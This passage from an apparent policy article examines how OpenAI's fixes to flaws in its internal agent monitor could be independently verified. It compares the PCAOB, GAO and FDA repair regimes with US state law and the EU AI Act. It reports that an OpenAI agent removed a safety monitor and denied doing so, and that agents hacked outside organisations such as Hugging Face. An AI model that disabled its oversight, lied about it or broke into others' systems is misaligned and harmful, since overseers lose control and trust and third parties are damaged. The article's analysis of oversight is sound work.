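Assessors have some guidance, although embedded assessment is new. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also listed the monitoring of internal agents among the three areas that companies should open to assessors first.

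OpenAI already knows what its employees can see, so the lack of an industry standard also doesn't explain the gap between the program and Altman's promise. The critics are right about this, although OpenAI may still widen the access later. Transluce plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027.

A verifier could retest the patches for most of the findings with the full report, the code, the live settings and permission to test, without an employee's full access. Slack would be more useful for finding problems missing from the report, because engineers might have discussed doubts about a repair there or mentioned another gap like the one in Codex monitoring.

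### The dismissed researchers

Three weeks before METR published its findings about the monitor, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, one of whom had worked closely with METR. OpenAI said on October 1 that an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

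The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact.

The two sides disagree about the reasons for the firings. Korbak says OpenAI objected, verbally but not in writing, to how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak said. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had accessed an executive's email. By Wang's account, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not completed a request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

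OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its information policies. It did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if, for example, Korbak gave METR information believing the job allowed it, and OpenAI disagreed.

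In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information. They said abrupt firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak up, and they worried that OpenAI might use the case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

OpenAI kept working with METR and agreed to more work in November. The assessors' limited contact with employees is closer to what the letter predicted, but nobody has shown that the firings led to those limits, which OpenAI may have planned anyway.

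The case matters for the patches because the engineers who made them could provide some of the most useful evidence. An engineer who knows that a repair is incomplete may not tell an assessor if it is unclear which conversations could get them fired. Without settling the dispute, OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling staff in writing what they may share with an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

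## How other fields confirm repairs, and what AI law requires

OpenAI's assessors can check only what OpenAI has agreed to show them. In some other fields, an official body decides whether someone else's repair is good enough. No AI law in force in December 2026 requires an outsider to check OpenAI's patches, although a European regulator could choose to check them.

### Audit firms and the PCAOB

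The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit US public companies. Its inspectors review a firm's quality-control system, meaning the policies, training and internal checks behind its audits, as well as some of the audits themselves. When they find a weakness in that system, the PCAOB tells the firm but leaves the criticism out of the public inspection report.

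The firm then has 12 months to show that it has dealt with the problem, according to the PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023). PCAOB staff evaluate the firm's evidence, and the board decides on each criticism separately. If the board rules against the firm, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a review. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the PCAOB publishes the criticism. The PCAOB also keeps a public list of firms that failed, according to its *Remediation* page.

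The staff consider whether the firm changed something, whether the change addresses the criticism and its cause, and whether it is adequately designed. They also consider whether the firm put the change into practice in time and whether it works.

The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff discussion paper that the board has not approved, compares outcomes at 34 firms. Firms tended to fail when they made claims without evidence. One asserted that all its staff exercised due professional care but had no policies, training records or monitoring to support this. Narrow repairs also tended to fail. A firm criticized for how it tested accounting estimates, for example, might introduce a form that covered only one type of estimate, much as a software patch might block the reported attack but miss its variants.

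A firm meets the PCAOB's standard for remediation if it has "demonstrated substantial, good-faith progress", according to the PCAOB's *Discussion Draft Staff Guidelines for Developing a Satisfactory Remediation Plan*. DLA Piper's *PCAOB staff issues Spotlight on public accounting firm quality control remediation* (2023) notes that the firm need not "completely and permanently cure" the problem. A firm that has made strong efforts can pass even if a later inspection finds the same deficiency. So when a criticism stays private, the firm may have only partly corrected the problem.

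Some firms fail, and the PCAOB published previously private criticisms from one report in March 2026 and two more in September. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) examined 158 such disclosures from 2004 to 2012 and found that the number of published deficiencies affected whether smaller audit firms gave up their PCAOB registration, so publication can have serious consequences. These counts do not give a failure rate because they leave out the firms that passed.

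### Federal agencies and the GAO

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. When it finds a problem, it usually recommends a correction in a public report. The agency then has 180 days to tell Congress what it has done, but no general deadline for finishing the work.

GAO staff decide when to close a recommendation by asking for evidence, such as a new policy or test results, and considering whether the agency has done what the recommendation intended. GAO's website shows whether each recommendation is open, partly addressed, closed as implemented or closed as not implemented. The last category lets readers distinguish repairs that GAO has stopped expecting from completed ones.

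GAO measures how many of its recommendations agencies have implemented after four years, which is typically about three-quarters. It cannot force an agency to act, so the rest can stay undone for a long time, though Congress and the public can see which ones they are.

GAO also reports the scale of security problems without publishing instructions for attackers. In 2016 it reviewed computer security at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The public report contained 15 recommendations and disclosed that a restricted report recommended another 166 specific actions.

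### Manufacturers and the FDA

The FDA itself checks repairs by the companies it regulates, including makers of drugs and medical devices. If it finds significant violations, often during an inspection, it can send a warning letter. The company normally has 15 working days to reply with its corrections or a plan for them. The repairs may take much longer and have no standard deadline.

The FDA can issue a close-out letter once it has evaluated a company's corrections and they appear to have addressed the violations. Under its policy, a company's promise to act or report that it has acted is not enough. FDA staff must verify the corrections, often by inspecting the company again.

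The FDA publishes warning letters, with confidential business information removed, and close-out letters. A missing close-out letter does not prove that a violation continues, because the FDA may not have checked yet. Later inspections can reopen an issue after a close-out letter, since the letter does not guarantee that the repair will last.

### What would suit findings about AI safeguards

The FDA's rule on evidence would suit OpenAI's patches best. Under it, an outsider would close a finding only after verifying the repair, and the company's own report of a repair would not be enough. The PCAOB's private period would also be useful, because it gives a company time to repair a flaw and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to do so quickly.

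Twelve months would be far too long, however, because agent use at OpenAI is growing fast and the monitor can change within weeks. For a serious flaw, 30 or 60 days would make more sense, with extensions only if the company had put another protection in place in the meantime.

Good-faith progress is also the wrong standard for OpenAI's patches. It makes sense for an audit firm that has to retrain hundreds of people, but an agent could still exploit a partly repaired monitor no matter how hard OpenAI's engineers had worked on it. If a later test gets past the monitor, that result should count for more than evidence of effort.

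The PCAOB's penalty is to publish the full criticism, which would be too risky for an unrepaired flaw in a monitor. A regulator could instead publish that a serious flaw was still unrepaired after the deadline, without explaining how the flaw works.

When an audit firm fixes the problems it was criticized for, the criticisms stay private, so the public cannot see what it repaired. GAO's system is better on this point. For OpenAI, a public list could give each finding's number, severity, status and last test date, while the full descriptions could stay in a restricted report.

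### State law in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Neither requires an independent retest of a repair. The table compares them with the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Must the company correct a safeguard flaw? | Must it report the flaw? | Must an outsider check the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Only if its own published framework commits it to | Only if the flaw is part of a reportable incident | No |
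| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Much the same, but sooner | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the flaw leaves a serious risk from a covered model inadequately controlled | If it is part of a serious incident, or if the regulator asks | Not automatically, but the regulator can order an evaluation |

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must address risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This concerns the kind of monitoring METR and Redwood studied. But OpenAI writes its own framework, and the law sets no deadline for repairing specific flaws. If OpenAI promised in its framework to repair serious monitoring flaws within 30 days, California could enforce that promise.

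A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a model using deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A flaw that two researchers find by reading code would not meet this definition by itself, though an agent's use of that flaw might.

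The OpenAI agent reportedly removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, which seems to fit part of the definition. Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether the incident increased catastrophic risk enough to be reportable.

OpenAI also has to send California regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It could describe the patches in these summaries, but they are exempt from the state's public records law.

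SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably include an engineer's honest and reasonable mistake about a patch. The rule therefore gives developers less reason to test their repairs than to avoid lying about them.

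The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and the protections against them, but this does not require the developer to hire any. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before the bill passed.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act does not apply until January 1, 2027, so it did not bind OpenAI when the company made its patches.

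### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act goes further, requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, to assess and reduce the risks those models could pose across the EU. Providers must also protect the models with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. If a flaw in monitoring left a serious risk from such a model uncontrolled, the provider would have to reduce that risk, but it could do so without repairing the flaw, for example by no longer using the affected agents.

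OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show that it meets these duties. The risks the code covers include humans losing control of a model. Signatories generally have to involve independent external evaluators when they assess a model's systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. The code does not require the evaluators to retest each repair.

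It does set deadlines for initial incident reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. The company must describe its response and explain the cause of the incident as far as it knows. As under SB 53, an unexploited flaw would not normally trigger a report.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk. Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). If the law covers the patches, the AI Office has most of the powers it would need to have them retested.

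That last condition is in dispute. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the act's research exemption covers testing. OpenAI could argue that the work of its internal agents, some of which run on unreleased models, is research. The argument would be weaker for an everyday coding agent running on a model that OpenAI already sells in Europe.

### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

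In October 2026, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies because their agents had hacked outside organizations (Hugging Face, in OpenAI's case). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report.

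Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Inside IT reports that the Commission at first confirmed only that it had written to more than 30 AI companies, without naming them. In October, Virkkunen may simply have named two companies that had already been sent requests.

Virkkunen said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". All three are relevant to the patches, although the last may refer mainly to customers' use of AI. The requests came before METR published its findings on October 22, so they cannot have been a response to OpenAI's patch claim. The Commission could still ask about that claim, for example how many findings OpenAI considered in scope and what tests its staff had run.

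On October 9, the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific advisers about loss-of-control incidents and how well people can monitor models, according to its *AI scientific panel* page. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, which an OpenAI engineer could use to report a failed repair outside the company.

An answer to the Commission would still be OpenAI's own account, but it would be better evidence than a remark to an evaluator because the AI Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The public might never see the answer. By early December, the Commission had not announced any finding about OpenAI's monitoring.

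### Proposals and voluntary pledges

Three proposals in the US Congress would require more checking, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

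FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organizations. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including internal deployment. It would also let CAISI, the government center that tested ChatGPT Agent in 2025, require companies to maintain meaningful human oversight. That power could cover an agent monitor, but the summary does not mention retests of individual repairs. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, they would not have applied until mid-2028.

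In November, OpenAI, nine other companies and six countries also signed a voluntary pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines.

OpenAI and five other companies later agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. They did not set a deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor could examine the patches, but the published commitments do not require it.

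### Should outside checks be mandatory?

In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate to make audits of AI models mandatory and independent. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to." OpenAI's summer agreement supports this point, because it produced no public test of the repairs.

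A legal duty would also help the companies that already cooperate. An AI company that lets outsiders examine it and publish its failures can look worse than a competitor that keeps its failures secret. If every large developer had to do the same, openness would be less of a disadvantage.

Cost is a weak objection to retesting a short list of known flaws. OpenAI could easily afford a retest even if it took twelve person-weeks, twice as much work as the original exercise.

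Checking every safeguard at every AI company would cost much more, and few people have the necessary skills. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety. The office sent its first requests to more than 30 companies. Regulators could start with serious flaws at the largest developers. The PCAOB similarly inspects the biggest audit firms every year and smaller ones every three years.

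The need for secrecy is a more serious problem, since each additional person who knows how to get past a monitor could leak the method. But this is mainly a reason to limit who sees the evidence. A public body can do that and still publish how many problems it found, as GAO does with its restricted reports.

The hardest objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality-control systems. *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in September it adopted amendments easing its quality-control standard. Easing a rule does not prove capture, since some rules cost more than they are worth.

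The same month, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questioned a remarkable improvement in the largest firms' inspection results. The firms may have become better at auditing, or the inspectors less demanding. Outsiders struggle to tell which, because the inspections are one of the few objective measures of audit quality. An AI regulator that reported a sharp fall in unrepaired flaws would face the same question.

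Companies can also influence the rules before a regulator exists. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is one journalist's reading of a draft, but it is a reason to check who writes the definitions in any law on AI audits. A loose term such as "production safeguards" could let a company leave its worst flaws out of a mandatory retest.

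Voluntary checks have this problem too, because the company chooses the assessor and can end the relationship. A law could reduce it by having the regulator assign the assessor and send a random sample of closed findings to a second assessor who had not seen the first one's results. If the second assessor often bypassed repairs that the first had approved, the regulator would have evidence that its checks were too lenient.
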